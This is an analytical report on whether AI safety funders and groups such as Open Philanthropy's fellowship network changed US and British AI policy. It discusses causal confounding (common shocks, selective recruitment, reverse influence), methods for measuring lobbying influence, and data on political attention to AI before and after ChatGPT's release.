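# Did AI safety groups change government policy? Common shocks, selective recruitment and reverse influence

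## What does it mean to say that AI safety groups influenced a government?

AI safety organisations are non-profit groups, think tanks and funders that work mainly on severe risks from advanced AI, such as systems that people cannot control or that help someone build a biological weapon. Over the past decade they have paid for research, trained policy staff, briefed legislators and sent advisers into government, chiefly in the United States and Britain. Governments there and in the European Union have since adopted some of the ideas these groups put forward. The groups may have influenced those decisions, and both critics and admirers often take the sequence of events as proof that they did. But officials and advocates can also come to agree for reasons that have little to do with the advocates' efforts. Telling these cases apart requires working out whether the governments would have adopted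 the same ideas without those efforts.

### The organisations, their money and their ties

Much of the field's money and staff come from effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good. EA began at Oxford with a strong interest in cheap ways to save lives, such as mosquito nets. Many of its members later turned to AI because they expected it to transform civilisation.

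The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. When it announced the new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) took credit for having "jumpstarted" the field from 2015, seven years before ChatGPT was released. By October 2023 it had spent more than $330 million on preventing harm from future AI, according to *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023). In Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, its president, Emily Oehlsen, gives annual totals of $168 million for 2024, $351 million for 2025 and over $1 billion expected for 2026. These totals include technical research, security and recruiting new people to the field, so they don't show how much the funder spends on reaching officials.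 More than $70 million of recent money, for example, goes to Redwood Research, a technical laboratory.

Other funders are much smaller. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 digest based partly on guesswork, puts Coefficient's 2025 giving at about $400 million. It puts Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, at $60 million and SFF, a fund that Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn finances, at $35 million.

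Some of the recipients are institutions with many other interests, such as the RAND Corporation, an old and influential think tank, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) opened in 2019 with Open Philanthropy as its main donor. Several newer groups work only on AI policy, and Matsakis found a cluster of them that had appeared in Washington in the months before October 2023. Their funding sources differed. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy was funded indirectly by Open Philanthropy, but the co-founder of Americans for Responsible Innovation said he was paying for it himself, and the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute started with money from anonymous donors in technology and finance.

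These organisations have several kinds of recorded ties with officials. A funder may give a grant to a think tank whose researchers advise government. A non-profit may pay the salary of a fellow who works inside a legislator's office or an agency, which the US Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows. People also take government posts themselves. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2023) reported that Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had once been a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, sat on the British government's AI taskforce in 2023 while his research centre was one of the government's partners for its AI summit. Some groups brief or lobby officials directly. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute told Matsakis that it had met two dozen lawmakers within about two months of its launch, and the Center for AI Safety, an Open Philanthropy grantee, had just registered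 its first federal lobbyist. The loosest tie is the open letter, which addresses officials in general rather than any one of them. The best known is the Center for AI Safety's statement of May 2023 on the risk of extinction from AI, which leading figures at the AI companies signed.

### Politico's investigations of 2023

The standard version of the influence claim comes from Brendan Bordelon's October 2023 Politico article, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Bordelon traced the advisers' funding to the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy had in effect created the year before, with nearly $3 million set aside for its first fellows. Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, was running the Senate's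 inquiry into AI rules with Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each of whom had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licensing AI companies and whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Bordelon found other fellows at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State and on two important congressional committees.

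Bordelon then turned to Open Philanthropy's grants. It had given RAND $5.5 million for work on AI in April 2023 and $10 million for biosecurity in May. CSET had received $55 million ahead of its launch and $42 million more in 2021. Bordelon also documented links with the companies that any AI rules would bind. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Moskovitz invested in OpenAI's rival Anthropic, and Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants on AI governance, sat on Anthropic's board. In an April 2023 email, Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist, wrote that he had shared a detailed licensing proposal with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. RAND's spokesman confirmed it.

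Politico drew a larger conclusion from this record, that the network was pushing policymakers to put an AI apocalypse at the top of their agenda, possibly diverting attention from present harms and benefiting leading AI companies. A second Politico feature at the end of the year, *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, went further and described effective altruists as "dominating" the approach of the White House, Congress and think tanks. Its most specific claim of influence was that RAND had played a crucial part in drafting President Biden's executive order on AI.

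The other evidence that the network had an effect, and not just a presence, came mostly from critics. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had co-written the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Politico that Congress might get only one chance to act on AI before it stopped paying attention, and he feared the network would steer it away from the problems of systems already in use. One anonymous researcher called the movement's arrival "an epic infiltration". Another said officials heard about existential risk so often that they came to take it as given. These critics were informed, and some were close to the events, but none could see what Congress would have done without the fellows.

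Retellings of a news story tend to present ties to government as influence on policy. Bordelon wrote only that the fellows were involved in negotiations that would shape AI policy. Four days later, Lazzaro (2023) wrote in a Fortune newsletter, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, that they were "directly influencing AI policy". A later Washington Examiner headline, *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, also moves directly from placement to influence.

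The people and organisations Politico named responded to its reporting. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, said Open Philanthropy had played no active role in screening, training or placing the fellows and also funded people who did not share its worries about catastrophe. He rejected the charge that licensing would protect OpenAI and Anthropic, saying such rules would burden those companies and spare smaller ones. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the fellowship did not pursue particular policy goals. He later said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that Horizon refuses money from donors who hope to influence specific policy outcomes. RAND and CSET said funders did not shape their findings. Blumenthal's office said he made his own decisions. Young's office said its fellow had little to do with AI, and an aide at the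 Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow had worked largely on a law about semiconductors and research. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, told Politico that a broad set of experts now recognised the risks his organisation had raised.

Zwetsloot did not tell Bordelon what share of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy, but US tax filings have since provided a partial answer. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a tally of those filings, lists $30.1 million in grants to Horizon from 2022 to 2024, of which $11.8 million, or 39%, came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. The next two institutions on the list gave $14 million between them, but they pass on money for donors whom the filings do not identify, so the true share could be higher.

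Most of these replies answer a charge of control, but a group can influence policy without controlling anyone. A fellow who takes instructions from nobody can still persuade a senator to add a clause, and a fellow can spend two years in the right office without changing anything. Politico's reporting contains material to support both possibilities, influence and no influence. Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". The testimony may have affected him, but "underscored" implies that he was already afraid. At a film screening on Capitol Hill, Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, another AI safety organisation, pressed Representative Ted Lieu in person to restrict open-source AI. Lieu was noncommittal, and minutes later told Politico that he was not sure the threat was real.

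### What counts as influence

Political scientists have argued about the word for decades. Robert Dahl held in 1957 that one person has power over another so far as he can get the other to do what the other would not have done anyway. The contributors to a later journal issue, which Andreas Dür and Dirk De Bièvre opened with *The Question of Interest Group Influence* (2007), understood power as "control over outcomes". Both ideas lead to the same working definition. Let Y₁ be what a government did while an organisation was active, and Y₀ what it would have done had the organisation stayed out. Then

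influence = Y₁ − Y₀

and the trouble is that nobody ever observes Y₀, the counterfactual. The difference can be zero even when a group gets everything it asked for, because the government might have done the same unprompted. It can also run against the group's wishes, if its campaign provokes a backlash.

An observer can see preference attainment, which is how closely a policy matches what a group wanted, whatever the reason for the match. A group may get the policy it wanted on an issue where it did nothing, and *Structural lobbying power?* (2026) attempts to study that possibility.

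In November 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, cited polls in which 83% of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39% in the United States, and blamed the gap on Open Philanthropy's "propaganda money" (Fortune, 2025). This comparison does not show that the grants caused the gap, because the two countries also differ in their press, politics, labour markets and much else that could affect a poll. Measuring the grants' effect would require an estimate of what American opinion would have been without them, which the comparison does not provide.

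Y can also stand for several things. An organisation may change how much attention officials give a subject, the wording they use, the policy they choose or when they act, and success at one does not guarantee success at another. Senator Rounds, whose office had fellows funded by Open Philanthropy, told reporters in December 2023 that AI-assisted biological war kept him up at night. He also said that he would not put significant brakes on American AI companies while Chinese firms raced ahead. If the fellows had any effect on him (he might have worried about biological weapons regardless), it showed in his attention and wording, not in his choice of policy. Timing is the easiest of the four to overlook. A group that has a proposal ready may get a law passed two years earlier than it would have been otherwise, and two years could matter a good deal for a fast-moving technology.

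The answer depends just as much on what one imagines removing, because each tie might matter little even if the whole programme mattered a lot. Without a particular Horizon fellow, the senator's office might have taken another from TechCongress or the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which also pay for fellows in Congress. The influence would then be only the difference between the two people. Removing ten years of Open Philanthropy's grants would take away far more. Berger told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that organisations such as Redwood "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support", and that regulators could later hire the experts whom philanthropy trains.

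Funders need to know whether AI safety groups influenced a government so they can decide whether the next grant would change anything. Critics need to know so they can judge whether cutting off the money would bring back the policies they prefer. Officials have to judge how far their own views depend on whoever pays their advisers. The question matters to everyone else because, as Dür and De Bièvre argue, no one can say whether interest groups are good or bad for a democracy without knowing how much power they have.

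### Four explanations for the same pattern

Suppose an AI safety organisation has ties with a government, and the government then adopts a policy close to what the organisation wanted. At least four explanations fit these facts, and each is easier to follow as a diagram in which an arrow means "causes".

1. Influence: an arrow runs from the organisation's activity to the official's decision. Erase the activity and the decision changes.
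2. Common shock: two arrows leave a single event, one towards the advocates and one towards the officials, and no arrow joins advocates to officials. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 is the obvious candidate, since it made AI a leading topic in Congress and new advocacy groups appeared in Washington within a year.
3. Selective recruitment: the arrows start from what the official already believes. One leads to the policy and another to the tie, because a senator who worries about AI is more likely both to write a bill and to want a fellow who knows the subject. Erase the fellow and the bill survives.
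4. Reverse influence: the arrow runs from the government to the organisation. Advocates learn what officials will listen to and adjust what they ask for. One researcher told Politico that scary talk works on a policymaker for two meetings, after which an advocate with no practical proposal drops out of mind; that gives advocates a strong reason to propose what the government is already inclined to do.

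These explanations can all be true at once. Suppose a new chatbot alarms a senator, who takes on a fellow from an AI safety group. The fellow drafts a section of a bill that the senator would otherwise have left vague, and the fellow's former colleagues, seeing which section survived, write their next paper about it. This example involves a common shock, selective recruitment, influence on the government and reverse influence, so the useful question is how much each contributed.

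Companies, voters and rivalry with China can also influence AI policy. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on lobbying the federal government in 2022, according to Lazzaro. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife have given $25 million to Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigns on AI, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. The *Position Paper* from AlgorithmWatch, a group that concentrates on AI's present harms, raises the possibility that longtermism (the view that the far future deserves great moral weight) and effective altruism attract outsized resources because they suit Silicon Valley's ambitions. If so, the industry's preferences would help explain both the growth of the advocates and some of the policies they seem to have won. If only 39% of Americans expect AI to do more good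 than harm, legislators have reason to be cautious even if no advocate briefs them. Rivalry with China gives them a reason to be less cautious, as it did for Rounds.

AI licensing shows how hard it can be to separate these causes. Jason Matheny, the chief executive of RAND, a think tank with Open Philanthropy grants, recommended it to Congress in 2023. So did Sam Altman of OpenAI, a prominent AI company. If Congress had passed a licensing law, it would have matched both recommendations, and we could not have told from that alone which of the two organizations, if either, had brought it about.

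## Why does a map of ties not show who influenced whom?

Politico's reporting in 2023 mapped which funders paid for which fellows, and which senators' offices those fellows worked in. Offices with ties to safety groups could support those groups' bills much more often than offices without them even if the ties had no effect, so comparing the two does not establish influence on its own.

### An invented example with 200 offices

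In an invented example, 100 of 200 legislative offices already worry about severe risks from AI. Of the worried offices, 60% have a tie to a safety group and 70% back a bill that the group wants. Of the other 100, 10% have a tie and 20% back the bill. Ties have no effect, so within each set of 100 offices, those with a tie are as likely to back the bill as those without one. The following table shows the results.

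| Offices | Number | Back the bill | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried, with a tie | 60 | 42 | 70% |
| Worried, no tie | 40 | 28 | 70% |
| Not worried, with a tie | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| Not worried, no tie | 90 | 18 | 20% |
| All with a tie | 70 | 44 | 63% |
| All without a tie | 130 | 46 | 35% |

Offices with ties were almost twice as likely to back the bill, but all 90 supporters would have backed it even if every safety group had stayed away. The gap arises entirely because worried offices made up 86% of the tied offices and only 31% of the untied ones. Among worried offices, those with and without ties were equally likely to back the bill, and the same was true among unworried offices.

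That comparison requires knowing which offices were worried before they had ties, and nobody has such a list. An office's current statements about AI are not a reliable substitute, because a fellow may have written them. Older speeches are better, but controlling for an imperfect record of prior views removes only part of the gap in support between tied and untied offices. Suppose an analyst uses old speeches to sort offices into two piles, "worried" and "not worried", and correctly places 80% of each kind, with errors unrelated to ties or support for the bill. In the "worried" pile, 34 of 50 tied offices back the bill (68%), against 26 of 50 untied ones (52%). In the other pile, the figures are 10 of 20 (50%) and 20 of 80 (25%). Even after this control for prior views, ties appear to raise support by 16 percentage points in the first pile and 25 in the second.

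Without a measure of prior views, the analyst has only the 63% and the 35%. These figures fit equally well with a very different explanation, in which the tied and untied offices started out alike and the ties caused the whole gap. If that were true, the bill would lose about 19 of its 90 supporters without the ties. More data of the same kind would not help, because a parliament with 20,000 offices would yield the same two percentages, and both explanations would still fit them.

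### Why timing and direction do not settle it

Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, showed that this difficulty is general. They start from the question parents ask: if your friend Joey jumped off a bridge, would you jump too? A boy named Ian might say yes because Joey's example inspires him, which they call contagion and this report calls influence. Or Joey might have given him a parasite that suppresses the fear of falling. But the two might have become friends because they both like jumping off bridges, or because they met in a club for thrill-seekers. They might also have met through a love of roller coasters, which comes from the same thrill-seeking streak that makes them jump. Or they may both be standing on a bridge that is falling down. The differences matter for intervention because restraining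 Joey protects Ian only if something passes from one boy to the other.

The roller-coaster case causes the most trouble. Homophily is the tendency of similar people to form ties, and Shalizi and Thomas call it latent when the researcher has not observed the trait they share. They argue that latent homophily looks like influence. For example, an official and an adviser who have a tie may each have a hidden outlook on technology.

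1. What the adviser wrote last year is evidence of the adviser's outlook.
2. Because people with similar outlooks form ties, the adviser's outlook is evidence of the official's.
3. The official's outlook affects how the official votes this year.

So the adviser's paper predicts the official's vote even if the official never read it. The outlook came before both, so the paper's earlier date does not show that it influenced the vote. Controlling for the official's earlier votes doesn't show this either, since the same outlook can keep affecting new votes directly. Timing can only rule out some explanations. For example, a vote that nobody expected cannot have caused an earlier paper.

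Researchers have also tried to use the direction of ties. In a 2007 study of obesity among friends, Nicholas Christakis and James Fowler looked at friendships that only one person reported. If Ian names Joey as a friend and Joey doesn't name Ian, influence should run mainly from Joey to Ian, whereas a new fast-food restaurant would affect both of them. A stronger correlation in the expected direction therefore looked like a sign of influence. One could make the same argument about a senator who cites a think tank that never cites the senator.

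Shalizi and Thomas tested this reasoning on a simulated network of 400 people in which nobody influenced anybody. Each person had a hidden trait, which alone determined their behaviour. People with similar traits were more likely to know each other, and each person named one acquaintance as a friend, with a preference for people near the middle of the trait's range. Over 5,000 runs, the false influence was stronger in the direction that real influence would predict about 77% of the time, compared with about half for an unbiased test. This happened because the people named as friends differed systematically from those who named them, and because the trait's relation to behaviour was curved, so a straight-line regression fitted the two groups differently. Officials and their advisers could easily meet both conditions. Officials seek out prominent specialists, who differ from the average official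 in many ways.

Influence can also look like the effect of a personal trait. In another simulation, Shalizi and Thomas gave people one of two fixed traits and set their initial choices by coin flip. People then copied their neighbours, who mostly shared their trait. After a few hundred steps the trait predicted the choice, although the trait had no effect on the choice. The correlation also changed sign within a single run. Members of a defence committee might support an AI bill because people who know about defence tend to be cautious, or only because they talk mostly to each other and support happened to spread among them first. Shalizi and Thomas conclude that any two of homophily, influence and the effects of people's own traits can combine to look like the third.

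### The reflection problem

An older result by the economist Charles Manski concerns groups rather than pairs. As Shalizi and Thomas summarise it, Manski found in 1993 that, without strong assumptions about the form of the relationship, data generally cannot show how far a person's behaviour depends on the average behaviour of their group. He called this the reflection problem. A person and their mirror image move together, and an observer who knew nothing about mirrors could not tell which was leading.

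A little algebra shows where the information goes missing. Let *y* be an office's support for AI rules, *x* its prior worry, and ȳ and x̄ the averages of these across its committee. Suppose that

*y* = *a* + *b*ȳ + *c*x̄ + *d*x

Here *b* is the influence of colleagues' support, and *c* is the effect of sitting on a worried committee, which might hold more alarming hearings. But ȳ is just the average of the members' own *y*s, so it depends on x̄ too. Averaging the equation over the committee and substituting for ȳ gives

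*y* = *a*/(1 − *b*) + [(*c* + *bd*)/(1 − *b*)]x̄ + *d*x

and the data reveal only the whole quantity in square brackets. If *d* is 1, that quantity equals 1 when *b* is 0.5 and *c* is 0. It also equals 1 when *b* is 0 and *c* is 1. A committee whose members strongly persuade one another looks exactly like a committee whose members ignore one another and react to the same hearings.

### What would rescue the inference

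These problems don't rule out influence. Shalizi writes in his reading list *Homophily and Influence in Social Networks* (2025) that he is convinced social influence happens, but also that most social-science studies of it "provide us with no information whatsoever". He and Thomas suggest several ways to improve such studies, each of which requires something that a map of ties lacks.

The most direct solution is to observe the hidden trait. A researcher needs to record either everything through which the trait affects behaviour or everything through which it affects ties, not both. In Washington, the ties may be easier to record, because senators back bills for many reasons, while a single fellowship matches its fellows with offices through a narrower process that the fellowship and the offices could in principle document. Even a long list of recorded traits may still omit one that matters.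 Sinan Aral and colleagues matched users of a messaging service on 46 characteristics before estimating how far a new product spread by influence, but Shalizi and Thomas point out that the effect of any unrecorded trait that shaped both friendships and adoption would still have been counted as influence.

A researcher could instead ask how much of a correlation homophily could produce on its own, and treat any excess as influence. In the invented example, tied offices are 1.8 times as likely as untied ones to back the bill. For prior worry to explain all of that, it must be at least 1.8 times as common among tied offices. It is 2.8 times as common, so it can. If good evidence showed that worry had been at most 1.3 times as common among the offices that later formed ties, worry alone could not explain the gap. In the simplest linear case, the false correlation is the product of three numbers: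 how strongly the hidden trait shows in the adviser's behaviour, how alike linked people are, and how strongly the trait drives the official. All three involve the unobserved trait, so the regression cannot limit them, and the evidence has to come from outside the network data. Shalizi and Thomas left the search for usable bounds to future work.

If similar people cluster together in a network, a researcher may also be able to correct for a hidden trait by finding the clusters and comparing officials within each. Shalizi later wrote a paper with Edward McFowland on estimating influence by inferring people's hidden locations in a network. Comparing within clusters removes the bias only if the pattern of ties contains enough information about the hidden trait, and Shalizi and Thomas warn that assuming the wrong kind of cluster can make the estimate worse. The published record on AI advisers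 looks much too sparse for this method. The fellows whom Politico traced were spread so thinly that most offices would have one such tie or none, and its reporters were looking for that network in particular.

Shalizi and Thomas also outline a test that ignores the ties. It splits everyone into two random halves, checks whether one half's past behaviour predicts the other's, and averages the results over many splits. Because the test doesn't select people by their ties, it doesn't select people who resemble each other. But it has little statistical power, and it assumes that people affect one another only through behaviour the researcher has recorded. A private briefing would violate that assumption. A common shock that reached some offices months before others would also produce a false positive.

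### Three ways to measure influence

Political scientists who study lobbying have mostly tried to measure influence more directly. Dür (2008) compared the three usual methods in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*. He argues that process tracing, which reconstructs a single decision from documents and interviews, tends to underestimate influence because lobbying behind closed doors leaves gaps in the record.

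Another method is to ask people who was influential, which Dür calls attributed influence. It is inexpensive, and respondents can take every channel into account, from advertising campaigns to private dinners. But it measures what people believe, and some may not report their beliefs accurately. A group may exaggerate its influence to please its members or play it down to avoid provoking opponents. In European trade policy, non-governmental organisations complained that business had all the influence, while business lobbyists complained about the power of non-governmental organisations. Outside experts have less at stake, but they may repeat what they have read, such as Politico's reporting on Open Philanthropy's power, in which case their answers add no new evidence.

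For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed policy experts about industry influence on American AI policy. In 17 interviews in January and February 2024, they showed the experts a table of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence through academia in 10 and control of information in 9. But a channel that came up in every interview may still have changed little. The study calls it capture when industry influence produces policy against the public interest, and most interviewees did not think this had happened to American policy on general-purpose AI.

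The sample was small and not random, and the researchers found some interviewees through people they knew. Wei and colleagues contacted nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Ten of the 17 interviews were with people at advocacy groups, think tanks or a foundation, some of whom presumably compete with companies for officials' attention. Wei was also a fellow at RAND, which was part of the network that Politico had described a few months earlier. The answers could still be right, but company lobbyists might have ranked the channels differently. The researchers also asked only about harmful influence by companies, so the study offers no comparison with safety groups.

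In one of its interviews, a former congressional staffer said that companies can support academics who already hold views that suit them, "rather than paying them to change their view". A map of ties would show such a grant and the academic's opinion, even though the grant hadn't changed that opinion. The grant might still have had an effect by giving the academic more time and a bigger audience than a rival with other opinions.

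The remaining method is to measure preference attainment. It works for many decisions at once and can pick up the results of secret lobbying, because the outcome is public. Dür expects it to overestimate influence, but it can also miss influence. For example, if AI rules are rated from 0 (none) to 10 (the strictest imaginable), a company might want 0, a safety group might want 10 and the government might settle on 3. The company looks more influential because the outcome is 3 points from its position and 7 points from the safety group's. But if the government would have chosen 1 without the safety group's involvement, the group moved policy 2 points in its direction. Dür thinks this bias against extreme positions may explain the odd result that, in one version of the method, the United States had much less influence on the 1992 United Nations climate convention than the European Union or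 Japan.

### When the measures disagree

Oeri, Rinscheid and Kachi (2021), in *Lobbying Influence*, compared three measures of influence using a survey of 312 organisations with a stake in Swiss energy policy. They asked each organisation to rate its own influence and counted how often the others named it as influential. For those that had taken part in consultations on two major energy bills, they also compared the organisations' positions on up to 44 items with what parliament passed. The link between money and influence depended on the measure. Organisations with larger political budgets rated themselves as more influential, and others named them more often, but they were slightly less likely to get what they wanted. The odds were about 5% lower for each step up a seven-step budget scale.

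Oeri and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that richer organisations ran more public campaigns, which were associated with lower preference attainment. The other is that the government may have written these organisations' wishes into the first draft, so parliament could only take things away from them. Dür had recommended combining methods so that their biases offset each other, but admitted he did not know how to reconcile conflicting results. The Swiss results suggest that such conflicts will be common.

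Other studies find that neither money nor access reliably goes with success. *For lobbyists, money doesn't buy policy* (Democratic Audit, 2013) used three measures of influence and found that money alone did not make lobbying organisations more successful, though it was linked to certain tactics. *Party Collaboration as a route to Advocacy success?*, which Anne Rasmussen co-wrote, covers 478 advocates and 50 issues in five countries. It found that advocates who worked with political parties did not get more of what they wanted than those who did not. Ties to politicians may still help, because confounding can hide an effect as well as create one. If advocates turn to parties mainly when they expect to lose, an average result may be better than they would have managed alone.

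### Power and luck

The political philosopher Brian Barry usefully distinguished getting what you want from causing it. He defined luck as the probability of getting what you want without trying, and decisiveness as the amount by which trying raises that probability. *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005) sets out and criticises this distinction. In the invented example, the safety groups' luck is 45%, the share of all offices that would back the bill anyway, and their decisiveness is zero. Decisiveness is influence, Y₁ − Y₀, expressed as a difference in probabilities.

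Barry reserved the word "power" for the ability to overcome resistance. On his account, an actor is more powerful if its efforts can make a difference in a wider range of hostile circumstances. If Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, that makes Mexico luckier than Costa Rica but no more powerful. By this standard, a safety group shows little power when it wins the vote of a senator who already feared AI. Winning the vote of a senator who initially opposed the group's position would be a better test.

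The distinction also explains why the amount of lobbying is a poor guide to influence. Industry hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023, according to a count that Wei and colleagues cite. But a group may lobby hard because it is losing, or hardly at all because officials already give it what it wants. *Structural lobbying power?* (2026) looked for the second kind of group in a survey of interest group leaders in eight European polities during the Covid-19 pandemic. Larger organisations reported getting more of what they wanted even when they lobbied little. Business groups and economically more important sectors reported the same on Covid policy. These findings rest on the leaders' own perceptions, which may be mistaken, but they suggest that some apparent lobbying successes would have happened without lobbying.

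Scholars disagree about whether to call that luck. Keith Dowding, who developed Barry's ideas, described capitalists as "systematically lucky" because the way society is organised gives them much of what they want without their having to act. Lukes and Haglund object that a benefit which keeps recurring is not luck. Politicians need a healthy economy to win elections, so businesses constrain them just by operating as usual, and past political choices determined how tight that constraint would be. *Structural lobbying power?* similarly treats its results as a form of power.

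AI companies could have this kind of power, since governments want their investment. Safety groups have no factories or data centres to move abroad, so when a government does what they want unprompted, they seem lucky rather than powerful. But an official who needed no persuading in 2023 might have started worrying about AI because of researchers whom Open Philanthropy had supported years before. A study that compared the official's views before and after a 2023 briefing would find no change, so the agreement would look like luck even if the earlier grants had caused it.

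## Did ChatGPT's release move officials and safety groups at the same time?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and anyone could try it. According to the common shock explanation, the release influenced officials and safety groups separately. An official who started worrying about AI in 2023 might have done so even without a briefing that year or a decade of earlier grants.

A small equation shows what this predicts. Let the rise in an office's attention to AI between 2022 and 2023 be

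rise = *s* + *f* × *T*

where *s* is the effect of ChatGPT, *T* is 1 if the office has a tie to a safety group and 0 if it doesn't, and *f* is whatever the tie adds. If the common shock explains everything, *f* is zero. Attention should then rise abruptly after November 2022, including in offices and countries without ties, and the public and the advocates should move too. Offices with ties should rise by no more than offices without them.

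A general rise in attention would show that *s* is large but not that *f* is zero, because a safety group could add to ChatGPT's effect in the few offices it reached. Only a comparison of offices with and without ties to safety groups can provide evidence about *f*. Prior worry can distort that comparison too, since ChatGPT may have alarmed already worried offices more than the rest.

### Attention before and after the release

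Six measures of political attention to AI, news coverage of it and opinion about it all rose. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024*, from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), gives long-running counts of mentions of "artificial intelligence" in the legislative records of 80 countries and of AI bills in the United States. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* adds the number of witnesses at AI hearings in Congress. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) counts articles on a set of news websites. Two American surveys measure opinion. Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* covers the public, and *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) covers elected county, city and township officials.

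| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions of AI in 80 countries' legislatures | 1,247 (2022) | 2,175 (2023) |
| AI bills proposed in the US Congress | 88 (2022) | 181 (2023) |
| AI bills proposed in US states | 61 (2022) | 150 (2023) |
| Witnesses at AI hearings in Congress | 18 (2022) | 131 (2023) |
| AI news articles per month | 132 | 842 |
| US adults more concerned than excited about AI | 38% (December 2022) | 52% (July–August 2023) |
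| Local US officials who want government to regulate AI | 56% (spring 2022) | 74% (spring 2023) |

The survey of local officials is the best evidence that ChatGPT's release affected people whom the safety groups did not reach. Few if any township officials had a fellow of the kind Politico traced in Washington, yet support for regulation rose by 18 percentage points in a year. It rose most among Republicans, from 43% to 68%. The share of all officials who expected AI's long-term effects to be negative rose from 35% to 55%. Hatz and colleagues say they cannot rule out other influences during that year, but the 18-point rise is still a useful benchmark. If support rose by about as much in congressional offices with fellows, there would be little reason to credit the fellows with the change. No comparable survey of those offices seems to exist.

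Some of the increase would probably have happened anyway. By Stanford HAI's count, mentions of AI in legislatures grew almost tenfold between 2016 and 2023, which implies average growth of about a third a year before ChatGPT. At that rate, there would have been roughly 1,650 mentions in 2023, so the earlier trend could account for a little under half of that year's increase. This estimate is rough because growth varied from year to year. Governments had also been writing national AI strategies before ChatGPT, most actively in 2019.

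Attention did not rise everywhere, either. In 2023, 32 of the 80 countries had no mentions, while Britain, the United States and Australia accounted for 40% of the total. Safety groups have most of their ties in Britain and the United States. But Britain already had more than 1,000 mentions before 2023, and Spain, which is not a centre of AI safety advocacy, had the second-highest total over the whole period from 2016, ahead of the United States. The count includes every use of the phrase, so a minister's praise for AI in farming counts as much as a warning about extinction.

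The rise in news and social media was broader. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* found that five India-based websites had published very little about AI before the release, and that their coverage then grew about tenfold. *Linguistic Landscape of Generative AI Perception* (2024) tracked tweets about AI tools in 14 languages. ChatGPT drew 10,000 to 100,000 tweets a day, while no other tool had exceeded 10,000. In most of the languages, however, tweets about AI tools had already increased after OpenAI announced its image generator DALL·E 2 in April 2022, so the shock began on a smaller scale several months before ChatGPT's release.

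Sweden shows that ChatGPT's release could draw little response from a country's politicians. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) collected 74 opinion pieces about AI from Swedish newspapers, up to October 2023. Academics wrote 31 and politicians 14. Bruinsma and colleagues describe the Swedish parliament as relatively silent on AI while the European Union led on regulation. They also found more emphasis on near-term risks from 2022 onwards, although the most famous warnings of that period were about extinction.

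### What happened in the first eight months

ChatGPT was already out when Pew ran its first survey in December 2022. Before the second survey the following summer, OpenAI released the more capable GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing large models, and the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction. GPT-4's release and the safety groups' publications could all have contributed to the 14-point rise in public concern between the surveys.

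State legislatures moved earlier. LexisNexis' *ChatGPT draws state lawmakers' attention to AI* (24 March 2023) reported AI bills or resolutions in at least 28 states since January, compared with at least 17 in all of 2022. The two figures come from different trackers, so they are only roughly comparable. But the pause letter came out in March and the extinction statement in May, too late for either to have prompted most of those bills. The most direct sign of ChatGPT's own effect came in January 2023, when Representative Ted Lieu introduced a resolution asking Congress to ensure that AI was safe and ethical. ChatGPT had written the resolution, according to Spectrum News' *Lieu's ChatGPT resolution seeks better understanding of AI* (2023).

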